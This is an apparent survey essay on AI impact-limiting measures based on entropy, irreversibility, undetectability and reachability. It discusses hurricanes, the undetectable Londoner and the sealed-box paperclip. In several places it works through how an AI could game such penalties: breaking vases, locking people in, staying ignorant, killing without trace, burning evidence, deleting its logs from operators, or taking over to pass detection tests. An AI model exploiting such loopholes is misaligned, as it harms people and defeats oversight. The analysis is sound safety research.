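The method works only in a dissipative environment, one where some process has a preferred direction. If a billiard ball bounces around a table forever without losing speed, every movement is as likely as its reverse, so h is the same everywhere. In an MDP, the preferred direction can come from a rule, such as bricks that vanish when hit, or from details that the state leaves out, as with friction.

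In another experiment, tomato plants dried out by 2% per step unless the agent watered them. The value of h rose as the plants dried and fell when the agent watered them, so Rahaman and colleagues could turn it into a reward that closely matched the moisture restored. This worked because the plants deteriorated when left alone, but some things improve with time. In a garden where seedlings grow by themselves, h would rise as they grew. An agent that pulled them all up would return the bed to its starting appearance, which would lower h and incur no penalty.

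Rahaman and colleagues even propose rewarding agents for lowering h:

r̂ = −(h(s′) − h(s))

The purpose is to encourage an agent to "do hard things", meaning to seek out states that random behaviour rarely reaches. In Mountain-Car, this rewards driving uphill, which is also the task. The two uses are consistent, since one penalises rises in h and the other rewards falls. But an impact limit based on h could therefore permit very large changes. For example, it could allow an agent to turn a hillside of iron ore into a factory without penalty, because random behaviour runs in the opposite direction, from factory to rust.

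### Learning which event came first

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) object that a random policy may never visit the interesting parts of a complicated environment. Their method can instead learn from the agent's own experience while the agent is still training. It takes two observations from the same sequence, shuffles them, and trains a neural network to predict which came first. The timestamps show the correct order, so the method needs no rewards or human labels.

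*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls off a table is always at table height before it is in pieces on the floor. The ball bounces back up, so in a random pair of moments it is about as likely to be on the floor first as at table height first. If the network is very confident about which of two events came first, the change from one to the other is probably irreversible.

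Grinsztajn and colleagues call this quantity precedence. For an action that leads from s to s′, it is the fraction of all pairs of moments at which the agent is in s and in s′ where s′ comes first. A value near 0 means that the agent hardly ever returns to s, and a value of 1/2 means that the two states have no fixed order. They prove that the score is at least half the probability that the agent, following its current policy, will return to s, so a score of 0.05 implies a return probability of at most 10%. However, the bound applies to what the agent does, not what it could do, so opening a door will look irreversible if the agent never closes doors.

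Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward when the reversibility score falls below a threshold. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) instead rejects the action and makes the agent choose again until it picks one that meets the threshold.

Three experiments show what each version can do:

- On a lawn with a winding path, an agent trained by a standard method took short cuts that turned the grass brown. With RAE it kept to the path, although nobody had told it that the grass mattered.
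- In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to balance an upright pole. Standard agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000 steps of a possible 50,000. An agent that acted at random lasted all 50,000 when RAC rejected every action scoring below 0.4.
- In Sokoban, RAE made a standard agent get stuck less often, and the agent learned to solve virtually all levels. Only about 1% of actions in the game are irreversible, which makes them hard to learn. Some others take a long time to undo, and in one of Ferret's examples it takes 17 actions to get a box back from a wall.

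The Cartpole result is impressive, but the filter can work from the first step only if the network has already learned from other episodes in which the pole fell. This requirement is acceptable in Cartpole, but it is a serious limitation for preventing a disaster that must not happen even once.

About half of all Sokoban levels cannot be solved without an irreversible push, for instance because a target lies next to a wall. RAE penalizes the push but allows it, whereas a perfect RAC filter would block it and make those levels impossible. Only the task reward distinguishes a push that leaves a box stuck on its target, as the player wants, from one that leaves it stuck one square away and ruins the level, because precedence treats both pushes alike.

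### Successors since 2022

Most later work concerns robots that must learn without a person putting things back after each attempt. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to detect when the robot is stuck in an irreversible state, so that it can ask for help.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, list four weaknesses of precedence. The network can learn quirks of the policy that produced its data, the fixed time window misses reversals that take longer than the window, a single threshold applies to every situation, and the method has no way to undo a bad step. They replace the network with a direct count. After each action, the agent checks whether it returns to the earlier state within K steps, and it keeps a running average of the results for each state-action pair.

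They add a "rollback", which returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. In a standard grid world with a cliff, the full method reduced falls by more than 99.8%. Most of the improvement came from the rollback, according to their ablation tests, which remove one component at a time. But a rollback is possible only where somebody can restore the previous state at will, as in a simulator. Every action in such an environment is reversible, so the result provides little evidence about how to avoid irreversible actions elsewhere.

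*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) raises a more basic objection. If a cube falls off a table and lands where the robot's arm cannot reach it, every state from then on is identical to the last, and two identical states look the same in either order. A network trained to order events therefore cannot distinguish a cube that is permanently out of reach from one resting harmlessly on the table. This is a serious problem for a robot that needs to know whether it is stuck, but it matters less for an impact limit, which has to penalise the fall itself, because the fall does have a clear order.

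Shaik and Venkataraman determine what is recoverable by saving the simulator's state, searching for a way back, and then restoring the saved state. They label a state irreversible only if the search fails, and 28.3% of the 44.9 million transitions in their dataset have that label. The labels seem closer to an upper bound on irreversibility than to the lower bound they describe, since a failed search may have missed a way back.

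Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to using the path formula for entropy production. Their aim is to notice when something has gone wrong in an agent's surroundings, such as a faulty sensor or motor. They train one model to predict the next state from the present one and another to predict the present state from the next. The signal is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

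i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

The detector raises an alarm based on how far i departs from its normal value at that point in an episode. Of the fifteen detectors tested in six environments, it separated normal from faulty behaviour best overall. When only the backward model was removed, the remaining forward model did about as well on that measure, did better on another, and raised the alarm sooner, so the paper recommends using the forward model alone.

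Mittag and colleagues do not present i as an estimate of physical entropy production, partly because the formula for it requires running the experiment backwards, and few actions have an obvious reverse. They instead give both models the same action label. In fault detection, the part of the method that came from thermodynamics contributed nothing measurable, but this does not rule out a use for backward models in limiting impact.

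### A ring on which nothing is lost

Entropy production, the h-potential and precedence can give completely different results for the same process. For example, the robot that circulates among three rooms moves clockwise with probability 0.9 and anticlockwise with probability 0.1. It produces 1.76 nats of entropy per step, or about 1,760 nats over a thousand steps (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms and k set to 1). Yet the robot can still reach every room, usually within a step or two.

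The h-potential is flat on this ring if the robot is equally likely to start in any room. The clockwise changes in h must add up to zero over a full circuit, because the robot ends where it began, so no choice of h rises on average and the regulariser makes h constant. If every recording instead begins in room A, the robot is less likely to be there later, so A gets a lower h than the other two rooms. That difference is due to where the recordings began, not to irreversibility.

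Precedence depends on the time window. If the network compares only successive states, A comes before B 90% of the time, and the step looks fairly irreversible. If it also compares states two steps apart, A and B are equally likely to come first. The robot gets from A to B with probability 0.9 in one step and 0.01 in two, for a total of 0.91. It gets from B to A with probability 0.1 in one step and 0.81 in two, since two clockwise steps from B lead through C to A, and the total is again 0.91. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that precedence tends to 1/2 over long sequences for any two states the agent keeps returning to.

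The table compares the biased ring with three other processes. In the two-room case, the robot is equally likely to start in either room, and its next room is B with probability 0.9 whichever room it is in.

| Process | Entropy production | h-potential | Long-run precedence of the earlier state | State lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, both directions equally likely | 0 | flat | 1/2 | no |
| Ring, 0.9 clockwise | 1.76 nats per step | flat | 1/2 | no |
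| Two rooms, drift towards B | 0.51 nats in total | higher in B | 1/2 | no |
| Vase breaks and cannot be mended | infinite | higher when broken | 1 | yes |

The h-potential responds to a system settling into its usual condition, as the car does in the valley, but not to steady circulation. Entropy production includes both. Only long-run precedence agrees with the last column in every row, but an agent would need very long sequences to measure it.

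Circulation is irreversible in the statistical sense used in *Identifying statistical indicators of temporal asymmetry using a data-driven approach* (2025), which requires only that an observer can infer the direction of time from the dynamics. *A Path-Space Formulation of Prediction in World Models* (2026) removed the time asymmetry from a trained predictive model and compared its forecasts before and after. On circulating data the forecasts became much worse, and the drop in accuracy grew with entropy production. On data from systems that merely settle down, the change made no difference. A good model of the world therefore has to represent circulation, but an impact limit that penalised circulation would discourage an agent from, for example, walking round a building in the same direction each day.

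### The disordering potential

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes agents that meet a user's targets without maximising anything. The user specifies an acceptable range for certain totals, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each, and the agent chooses actions that keep the expected totals within that range. Usually many different actions would do this, so the agent can prefer the safer ones.

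One of their safety criteria is the disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent malfunctioned or set out to cause disorder. They define it as the Shannon entropy of the sequence of future states under the policy that maximizes it. Shannon entropy is the average of −log probability, so it is zero when only one future is possible and log N when N futures are equally likely.

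One can calculate the disordering potential by working backwards from the end of the task, where H = 0. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The entropy that follows the choice of a is

H(s, a) = E[−log T(s′ | s, a) + H(s′)]

The first term is the randomness of the next step, and the second is the entropy still to come. Now suppose the agent chooses each action a with probability p_a. The choice adds entropy of its own, so the total is

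Σ p_a (H(s, a) − log p_a)

To find the largest value while the probabilities still sum to 1, set the derivative with respect to each p_a equal to a constant. This gives H(s, a) − log p_a the same value for every action, so p_a must be proportional to exp H(s, a). Substituting these probabilities into the total yields

H(s) = log Σ exp H(s, a)

where the sum runs over all available actions. Actions that open up more varied futures count for more. In a world without chance, exp H(s) is simply the number of different action sequences available before the end.

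That last fact reveals a flaw in the formula, which counts the agent's choice of action even though the definition concerns only sequences of states. If two buttons open the same door, the next state is certain, so its entropy is zero, yet the formula gives log 2. In general, the formula overstates the entropy by the uncertainty about the actions that remains once all the states are known. A control panel with 1,000 dead buttons would add 6.9 nats at every step. In a world without chance, summing over distinct next states instead of actions corrects the error. If chance is involved, one has to maximise the entropy of the next state directly, and the formula no longer holds.

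The correction exposes a more serious problem, which is that an agent can lower its score by doing irreversible damage. Suppose a robot has ten steps left and two actions, "break the vase" and "wait", and that neither has any effect once the vase is broken. The original formula gives 10 log 2, or 6.9 nats, whether or not the vase is already broken, because 1,024 action sequences are available in both cases. If we count sequences of states instead, an intact vase has eleven possible futures, since it can break at any of the ten steps or not at all, and the disordering potential is log 11, or 2.4 nats. A broken vase has only one possible future and a disordering potential of zero, so an agent minimizing the potential would break the vase immediately.

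Dima and colleagues warn against minimising any of their safety criteria outright, so this is not quite a refutation. They recommend adding several criteria together and sampling actions with probabilities that fall as the combined score rises. Another criterion is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar work. Because people rarely smash vases for no reason, the default policy would protect the vase, while the disordering potential would work against protecting it.

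The disordering potential also counts futures without regard to their importance. The ability to shuffle a pack of cards adds about 156 nats, the logarithm of the number of possible orders, while the ability to decide whether a city has electricity tomorrow adds at most 0.69, the logarithm of two. The order of the cards counts only if the state records it, so the designer's choice of coarse-graining largely determines the result.

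Other people's behaviour also adds to the total, because it is part of the transition probabilities. An agent could lower its score by making people more predictable, for example by locking them in their rooms.

Its main strength is that it measures what the agent could do as well as what it has done. A system with access to ten thousand bank accounts can produce far more varied futures than one with access to a single account, even if neither has moved any money. Dima and colleagues therefore describe the criterion as loosely related to power-seeking. Their numerical experiments concern other parts of the algorithm, so how well the criterion would restrain an agent in practice remains untested.

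### Agents that seek varied futures

Other researchers have proposed making almost the same quantity as large as possible. Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer's *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013) imagines a force that pushes a system towards states with more varied futures:

F = T_c ∇S_c

S_c is the entropy of the paths the system might follow over a fixed period under random disturbances. ∇S_c is the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, and T_c sets the strength of the force. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations, a particle in a box drifted to the middle, from where it could move in any direction, and a cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it balanced. They suggested that this tendency toward higher path entropy is connected to intelligence. No such force acts on real carts and poles, so a computer has to calculate the possible futures and apply the force.

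The maximum occupancy principle, which Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz, Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues set out in *Nature Communications* in 2024, applies a similar idea to agents that choose actions. The agent has no external reward and tries to maximise the entropy of its future actions and states, yet it behaves as though it had goals. Simulated agents seek food, for example, because an agent that starves can no longer vary its actions or states.

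The mathematics of the maximum occupancy principle is nearly the same as that of the disordering potential. If actions and states have equal weight and the future is not discounted, the value of a state under the principle obeys H(s) = log Σ exp H(s, a) exactly. Two buttons that open the same door count as extra variety by design, because variety of action is a goal in itself under this principle. Empowerment, a related measure, leaves out both duplicate actions and randomness that the agent does not control.

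An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle has reason to acquire whatever keeps its options open, such as energy, space and tools, and to resist anyone who would switch it off. Dima and colleagues want their agents to avoid such positions. But the opposite policy has its own dangers. An agent that only kept disordering potential low would let the pole fall, since a pole on the ground has very few possible futures. Wissner-Gross and Freer's cart keeps the pole upright because an upright pole can still move in many ways, and Grinsztajn and colleagues' filter does so because a fall is irreversible.

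## Dissipation as a sign that an effect is small

A stone thrown into a pond makes waves, which friction soon turns into a very slight warming of the water. An entropy budget would count that warming against the thrower, but most people would take the flat surface as a sign that the throw did no lasting harm. Armstrong and Levinstein build on this second intuition, arguing that an action certainly has low impact if every difference it makes is "lost in entropy" or disappears into a chaotic process.

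Using the idea requires a test for when a difference has disappeared. Armstrong and Levinstein keep their switched-off baseline and write X for the AI being on and ¬X for it being off. They would also put the AI in a sealed room to hide whether it is running, so that any visible difference comes from what the AI does. The room isn't meant to contain the AI.

### The largest difference between two worlds

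A direct comparison of the two worlds fails at once. Every fully detailed world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so it has probability zero in one of the two cases, and the relative entropy between them is infinite. Coarse-graining avoids this. If V_w is the list of values that Armstrong and Levinstein's chosen variables take in world w, their penalty is

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

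Nobody has to measure these variables, because the AI only estimates their probabilities. They offer protection because they are so numerous and varied that an AI trying to seize power would probably disturb some of them. An AI that already controlled the world could set them all to whatever values it liked, so the penalty has to deter it from trying to take control in the first place. In the comments on an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong (2012) suggests penalizing the largest deviation at any moment, so that an AI would gain nothing by taking over and then restoring the variables.

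The maximum is a poor choice, however. Armstrong and Levinstein expect more macrostates than there are particles in the reachable universe, so each one will have a tiny probability. Suppose there are 1,000 variables, each equally likely to be high or low when the AI is off. Every macrostate then has a probability of about 10^−301. If the AI forces 100 of the variables to "low" and doesn't affect the rest, each macrostate that is still possible has a probability of about 10^−271. R is therefore also about 10^−271, even though the AI completely controls a tenth of the variables. R approaches 1 only if the AI makes one exact macrostate nearly certain. Adding up the differences over all macrostates, which the 2012 post considers, gives almost 2 in this example, the highest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their formula, and this sum seems the obvious one.

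### The steered hurricane

Chaos makes any comparison of this kind difficult, because every act, down to the switching of a transistor, changes which hurricanes form a year later. Arbital points out that an impact measure may therefore reach its maximum whatever the AI does. If all the air molecules are going to end up somewhere else anyway, the AI incurs no extra penalty for arranging them into a hurricane over a city of its choice. Yudkowsky had raised the opposite worry in a comment on the 2012 post. He expected the AI to use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects and force the world back onto the course it would otherwise have taken.

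Armstrong proposes counting only differences that the AI can foresee. The AI should estimate the probability of an event with itself on and with itself off, and only then subtract. Suppose Florida has a 10% chance of a hurricane in a given month whether the AI is on or off. The difference is zero. But if the weather in the two worlds is unrelated by then, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of them has the hurricane, and a measure of actual differences would count that as an impact. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same reasoning to an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They do not count this as high impact, because all sorts of minor effects could have swung such an election.

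Paul Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the post, defended the approach with a simple model in which a hurricane happens if an odd number of small events in a large set occur. Changing any one event always changes the outcome, but it hardly affects the forecast unless the forecaster knows nearly everything about the others. If the AI controls one event and is 99% sure of each of 1,000 others, changing its event moves its estimated probability of a hurricane by less than two in a billion.

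This reply deals with the steered hurricane better than Arbital's objection suggests. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), no intelligence can predict the weather more than about ten days ahead, though an intelligence could partly control it by adjusting the inputs daily. Steering a hurricane therefore takes repeated corrections, each based on a new forecast. If a storm has a 1% chance of hitting a city with the AI off and a 90% chance under the AI's plan, comparing the two worlds attributes the full increase of 89 percentage points to the AI.

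Judging each correction separately also catches the AI's plan. A good forecast already includes any rise that could be expected, so it has no expected drift, and the corrections have to supply the whole 89 points on average. The plan would go undetected only if the rule capped each correction without capping their total, and the AI made hundreds of small ones.

Chen, Wang and Li's *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) trains a model to predict a similar difference to help agents choose actions, but does not propose a safety limit. The method copies a simulated state once for each possible first action, runs every copy for 12 steps with the same random noise and the same later actions, and records how far each outcome departs from the average. The shared noise cancels, and the method needs no specified reward. In simulated control tasks, models trained this way ranked actions better than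 models that predicted whole futures. But the added noise came from a separate process that actions could not influence. Actions do alter real weather, so after a few weeks the copies would have different storms, and the subtraction would no longer cancel them in individual runs.

### Effects on people one cannot identify

Some butterfly effects are predictable. In an example from the 2012 discussion, researchers ask an Oracle whether a computer program ever halts. The Oracle predicts that a "yes" would prove a theorem, which would lead to new physics and then to a new energy technology. Refusing to answer would be no safer, since the researchers would learn from it how much the answer matters. Armstrong's general reply is that an AI that foresees such effects will output nothing, and that its designers should define an empty output as having no impact. That may be safe, but the AI would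 then decline any question with an important answer.

Christiano suggested counting only the effects that occur outside the box within an hour. The operators would burn the box after thirty minutes, keep the answer, and read it after the hour ended. Yudkowsky asked whether this was anything more than a short time horizon and a small output. Christiano agreed that it was a formal version of "stay in the box" and doubted that anyone could extend it to an AI that does useful work in the world.

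Arbital's objection to foreseeability is that it might permit an AI to release a poison as long as the AI didn't know who would be hurt. How serious this is depends on the number of victims. Suppose the poison kills one person in a million in a city of ten million, where about 80,000 people die every year. No individual's chance of survival changes noticeably. The expected number of deaths rises by ten, while chance alone moves the annual total by about 280 in a typical year. The distributions of annual deaths with and without the poison overlap by more than 98%, so R is tiny even if the death total is one of the variables. If the poison instead kills one person in ten thousand, or 1,000 people, the overlap falls to about 8% and the penalty is large. Even then, the AI might avoid the penalty by curing enough diseases to keep the total constant. Arbital describes the reverse case, in which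 an AI offsets the lives saved by a cure with other deaths.

An AI can also lower its penalty by staying ignorant. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of survival, and an untested drug is equally likely to save her or kill her. Giving her the drug leaves her chance at 50%, so R is zero. If the AI first tests the drug and learns which it will do, giving it to her changes her chance by 50 percentage points either way. For any given action, more knowledge never lowers the expected penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the AI's limited foresight helpful because it separates accidental effects from deliberate ones, but it also gives the AI a reason not to check what its actions would do.

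Foreseeable effects can also be trivial. Naiff and Goel repeat the example of an AI that calculates that it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will significantly shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would add very little to the AI's total impact.

### Evidence that remains after fifty years

Armstrong had also imagined a more violent way to remove an AI's effects. The AI builds a paperclip in a sealed box, and antimatter and a bomb then destroy the box and its contents. As long as the explosion happens whether or not the AI was running, nothing that reaches the outside world shows whether there was ever a paperclip. Annihilating one gram of steel with one gram of antimatter would release three times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. A cap on total entropy production would forbid this, whereas on Armstrong's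 view the AI has done its task with almost no impact, although nothing useful remains because the paperclip is gone.

Armstrong (2013), in *Reduced impact AI*, replaces the antimatter with a private room, which somebody shakes vigorously after an hour, once the AI's mind has been overwritten. The test of impact is whether anyone could tell, fifty years later, that the AI had been on. The observer is hypothetical, a version of the AI with practically unlimited computing power. It examines the position and velocity of every particle in a thin slice of the future, S, and calculates

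P(S | X) / P(S | ¬X)

A ratio near 1 means the slice contains hardly any evidence either way. The real AI can't calculate this, so it estimates what its more powerful counterpart would find and chooses actions that keep the estimate low.

The positions and velocities given to the observer must be slightly imprecise. If they were exact and the laws of physics were deterministic, the observer could work backwards and recover everything, including the paperclip. Heat and chaos therefore destroy evidence only relative to some limit on what an observer can see, and setting that limit is again a choice of coarse-graining.

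Armstrong and Levinstein turn the test into a matter of degree. They give the observer a growing random sample of the data and record what share of the data the observer needs before the expected ratio, or its inverse, exceeds 10. An AI that remade the world would leave traces everywhere, so a small sample would be enough. Their formula sets R equal to this share. Because the share is larger when the AI is harder to detect, R has to be inverted before it can serve as a penalty.

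Suppose the data consist of independent yes-or-no facts, each with a 50% chance of "yes" if the AI was off and a 60% chance if it was on. Each fact multiplies the expected ratio by 1.04, and the observer needs 59 facts. If the chance with the AI on is only 51%, the observer needs about 5,760.

The average logarithm of this ratio is a relative entropy. Entropy production is also a relative entropy, but it compares a process with its reverse, while this penalty compares a world that had the AI with one that did not. If both worlds then evolve under the same random rules, the relative entropy between them can never increase. Dissipation therefore reduces this penalty as reliably as it uses up an entropy budget.

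*Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong, 2014) proposes setting the threshold for low evidence by comparing the AI with a second computer, which calculates digits of the number e in a similar room and is then deleted. The AI has low impact if the observer needs as much data to detect it, at odds of 90 to 1, as to detect the second computer. Armstrong notes that the AI could pass this test by taking over the universe and writing everywhere that the second computer had run, which would make both machines equally easy to detect. He suggests requiring evidence of the second computer that is not also evidence of the AI, but leaves the question open.

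An AI under this penalty would try to do nothing, so *Reduced impact AI* adds one exception. If a comet is approaching, the AI may send the coordinates for aiming a laser at it, and the observer takes the message as given when looking for further traces. The AI is then not penalized for saving the planet, but it is still penalized for escaping from the room. The exception does not make the message any less dangerous. More recent work on side effects has taken a different approach. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites Armstrong and Levinstein as background but builds on attainable utility preservation, which is based on what an agent can achieve rather than the traces it leaves.

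### A person who left no record

Armstrong and Levinstein explain why undetectable effects are small using the example of a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record survives. Given a partial description, nobody today could tell whether this person had existed. They call this "a definitional example of low impact".

This is reasonable as a claim about the present state of London, but it is a terrible guide to how an AI should have treated the Londoner. Suppose someone killed her at thirty and left no record of that either. If we can't tell from today's evidence whether she lived to seventy or never lived, we presumably can't tell that she died at thirty. By this standard, the killing had almost no impact. She might have had children, and different people might be alive now, but the reasoning about hurricanes applies to them too, since nobody could have predicted who they would be.

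*Reduced impact AI* suggests that a low-impact AI might make people's deaths more pleasant in undetectable ways. Armstrong offers this as an example of good that an AI could do without a special exception. An AI that made those deaths more painful and left equally few traces would get the same score.

An earlier test would help, because an empty bed and an unfinished job are plain evidence on the day after the killing. In the discussion of the 2013 post, Armstrong liked the idea of extending the slice to a whole stretch of time, and another participant proposed beginning that stretch an hour after the AI starts. That would protect most people most of the time, but it would not cover suffering that ended within the hour. The fifty-year test alone covers very little of anyone's life.

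The measure also rewards destroying evidence. An AI that has killed someone can lower its penalty by burning the body and the parish register, provided the fire leaves fewer traces than it removes. If the remaining facts go from 60% to 51% in the example above, the killing becomes about a hundred times harder to detect. The AI has the same reason to delete its own logs, which its operators need to find out what it did. Armstrong considers treating a camera feed as part of the permitted output, so that the recording would not add to the AI's penalty, but warns that watching the AI is not safe.

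Larger harms are much harder to conceal. One critic of the 2013 post imagined an AI that runs amok for 49 years and spends the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to recreate all the missing art and engineering, make new people with false memories, and catch the light that had already left the Earth. The critic then suggested, which seems far-fetched, that the AI could let the comet break up into a cloud of dust that hid the planet. Armstrong is probably right that no AI could conceal the loss of a civilisation, but concealing the death of one person whom nobody is looking for takes much less effort.

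### When scrambling is the harm

Burning a one-kilogram manuscript releases about 15 megajoules of heat and produces some 50 kilojoules per kelvin of entropy, as much as a one-kilowatt heater produces in about four hours. In both cases the heat soon dissipates. The heater has no other lasting effect, but the fire also scrambles the ink and paper. A reader would object to that scrambling, and the views based on irreversibility are meant to penalise it. On the undetectability view, however, the effect counts as smaller the more thoroughly the fire scrambles the ash, because less evidence remains of what burned.

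Whether dissipation is a sign of a small effect depends on which information it destroys. When waves on a pond die away, the water loses information about the stone, and the pond is otherwise as it would have been without it. The explosion in the sealed box likewise destroys a paperclip that the AI had only just made. Armstrong and Levinstein are right to treat dissipation as reassuring in cases like these. The irreversibility views are right about the fire in the library, because it destroys information that existed before the fire and would have lasted without it.

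The undetectability measure can register the second kind of loss if the lost thing would have survived until the test. Suppose the test takes place fifty years after the AI starts. If a manuscript that existed at the start is destroyed but would otherwise have lasted until the test, its absence is detectable. The death of a sixty-year-old woman probably isn't, because she would probably have died before the test anyway. The two worlds become alike again, as they do for the pond, but only because the years she would have lived have passed in both.

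Even knowing the age of the information isn't always enough to judge whether destroying it does harm. Patients who ask a hospital to shred their old records are glad to have that information destroyed.

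## Irreversibility as states that can no longer be reached

Several researchers define irreversibility in terms of reachability, meaning how easily, if at all, one can get from one state to another. By this definition, burning a manuscript is irreversible because nobody can get it back, but throwing a stone into a calm pond is not, because the pond settles and anyone can throw another. Reachability also has a basis in physics, where it is enough to define thermodynamic entropy.

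### Entropy from an order of states

Lieb and Yngvason, in *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, start from a single relation between equilibrium states, the states of a system that has settled down. A state Y is adiabatically accessible from X, written X ≺ Y, if some device can turn X into Y and then return to its own initial condition, with no other change except that a weight may have risen or fallen. The process can be as violent as one likes, and the device may include a clever scientist. If a gas behind a piston expands explosively, the expanded state is accessible from the compressed one but not the other way round. A falling weight can push the piston back, but the gas then has more energy than it had in its original compressed state.

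Nothing in this definition mentions heat, temperature or molecules. Lieb and Yngvason assume that every state is accessible from itself, that accessibility carries over along a chain of processes, and that two processes can happen side by side. They also assume that the relation holds at every scale, that one can divide a system and put it back together, and that a grain of dust makes no difference. To these six axioms they add the comparison hypothesis, which states that of any two states of a system, at least one is accessible from the other. The hypothesis must also hold for compound systems made of scaled copies of the original. They then prove that there is a function S for which

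X ≺ Y exactly when S(X) ≤ S(Y)

and that S adds up over separate systems. It is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, and it is the entropy of ordinary thermodynamics.

The proof also shows how to construct it. Choose two reference states such that X₁ is accessible from X₀ but X₀ is not accessible from X₁. The entropy of X is the largest share of X₁ that one can use in making X, with X₀ supplying the rest:

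S(X) = max {λ : ((1 − λ)X₀, λX₁) ≺ X}

For example, let X₀ be a kilogram of water at 20 °C and X₁ a kilogram at 80 °C. A kilogram at 50 °C then has an entropy of about 0.52, because one can make it using at most about 520 grams of the hot water, with 480 grams of the cold making up the rest. This leaves a little energy to lift the weight.

*Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics*, a critical survey of the law's many formulations, calls this result "true progress". The result is also the best argument for basing an impact limit on physics. Within its domain, entropy determines exactly which states can be reached from which others, so an agent that never let entropy rise would keep every earlier state within reach of an ideal engineer. Lieb and Yngvason wonder whether an ingenious reader will apply the same logical structure to another field. Whether it applies to rooms and cities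 depends mostly on the comparison hypothesis.

### States that cannot be compared

Suppose a robot can break either of two vases but cannot mend them. It cannot move in either direction between the states "only the first is broken" and "only the second is broken". No function S can describe this the way entropy describes water, because S would have to be at least as large in one of these states as in the other, which would imply that the robot could reach that state from the other. The number of broken vases never falls, so any change that would lower it is impossible. But that number is 1 in both states, even though the robot cannot move between them. Describing exactly what the robot can reach requires a separate number for each vase.

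The same problem occurs inside physics. *The entropy concept for non-equilibrium states* (Lieb and Yngvason, 2013) describes two copper blocks joined by a thin layer that conducts heat. An experimenter can warm either block by rubbing it, or wait for heat to flow between them. In one state, the blocks are at 200 K and 400 K. In another, both are at 250 K. Neither state can be reached from the other, because rubbing and waiting cannot lower the average temperature from 300 K to 250 K, or cool one of two 250 K blocks to 200 K.

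Such a state has a range of possible entropies. The lower limit, S₋, is the highest entropy of any equilibrium state that an experimenter could turn into it. The upper limit, S₊, is the lowest entropy of any equilibrium state that the experimenter could turn it into. For the unequal blocks, the limits are the entropies of the pair at a uniform 200 K and at a uniform 300 K. If the experimenter may also take the blocks apart and run an ideal heat engine between them, the range shrinks to a single value, the entropy of the pair at a uniform temperature of about 283 K.

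A single entropy therefore exists only relative to a sufficiently powerful set of tools. Equilibrium thermodynamics can assume comparability because its definition of accessibility allows any device. If the two vases are identical, the state in which only the first is broken has practically the same entropy as the state in which only the second is broken. An ideal workshop should therefore be able to turn one state into the other, but a robot without such a workshop cannot.

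Even with ideal tools, Lieb and Yngvason consider comparability highly implausible for non-equilibrium states in general. It would require a state with a strong flow of heat to be equivalent to one without any flow, which would mean that the flow could be turned on and off reversibly. They also doubt that an exploding bomb has a meaningful entropy, because nobody can reproduce its exact state. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) adds that systems whose parts are correlated may also violate the scaling rules. A city has all these problems because it is never in equilibrium, nobody can make a second copy of it, and half of it is not a smaller version of the whole. So there need not be a single entropy-like number that measures what has become unreachable in the world, and proposals for AI systems have to work with the reachability of particular states.

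### Keeping a way back

The oldest of these proposals protects the agent itself. Many learning algorithms assume ergodicity, which means that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter, for example, because it can't return to flight after a crash. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) requires a weaker property called δ-safety. A policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random moment can still return to its home state with probability at least δ.

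The return plan has to work given what the agent knows. Suppose an agent knows that one of two paths leads home, but has no idea which, and cannot correct a wrong turn. A way back exists, but the agent's best plan has only a 50% chance of success. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether δ-safe policies exist is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently.

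They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, using real elevation data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, and it had 15,000 steps. Its score was the reduction in its uncertainty about the terrain. Without the safety condition, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. With the condition, it scored 7,680 at δ = 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. All three settings therefore beat exploring without the condition, although the rover learned much less under the strictest setting than under the loosest. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later provided similar guarantees with less computation.

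The condition protects the rover's ability to get home, but it doesn't protect the Martian environment. If the home state specifies only the rover's position, the rover can crush anything on the way and still meet the condition.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains an agent to undo its work. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy learns to return everything to its starting state. Before each action, the reset policy estimates how well it could recover afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent does not take the action and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person has to step in.

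In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced these human interventions by 78% without making the task take longer. A simulated robot that pushed a puck needed half as many interventions as one trained in the usual way and eventually did as well. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and scored higher in the end.

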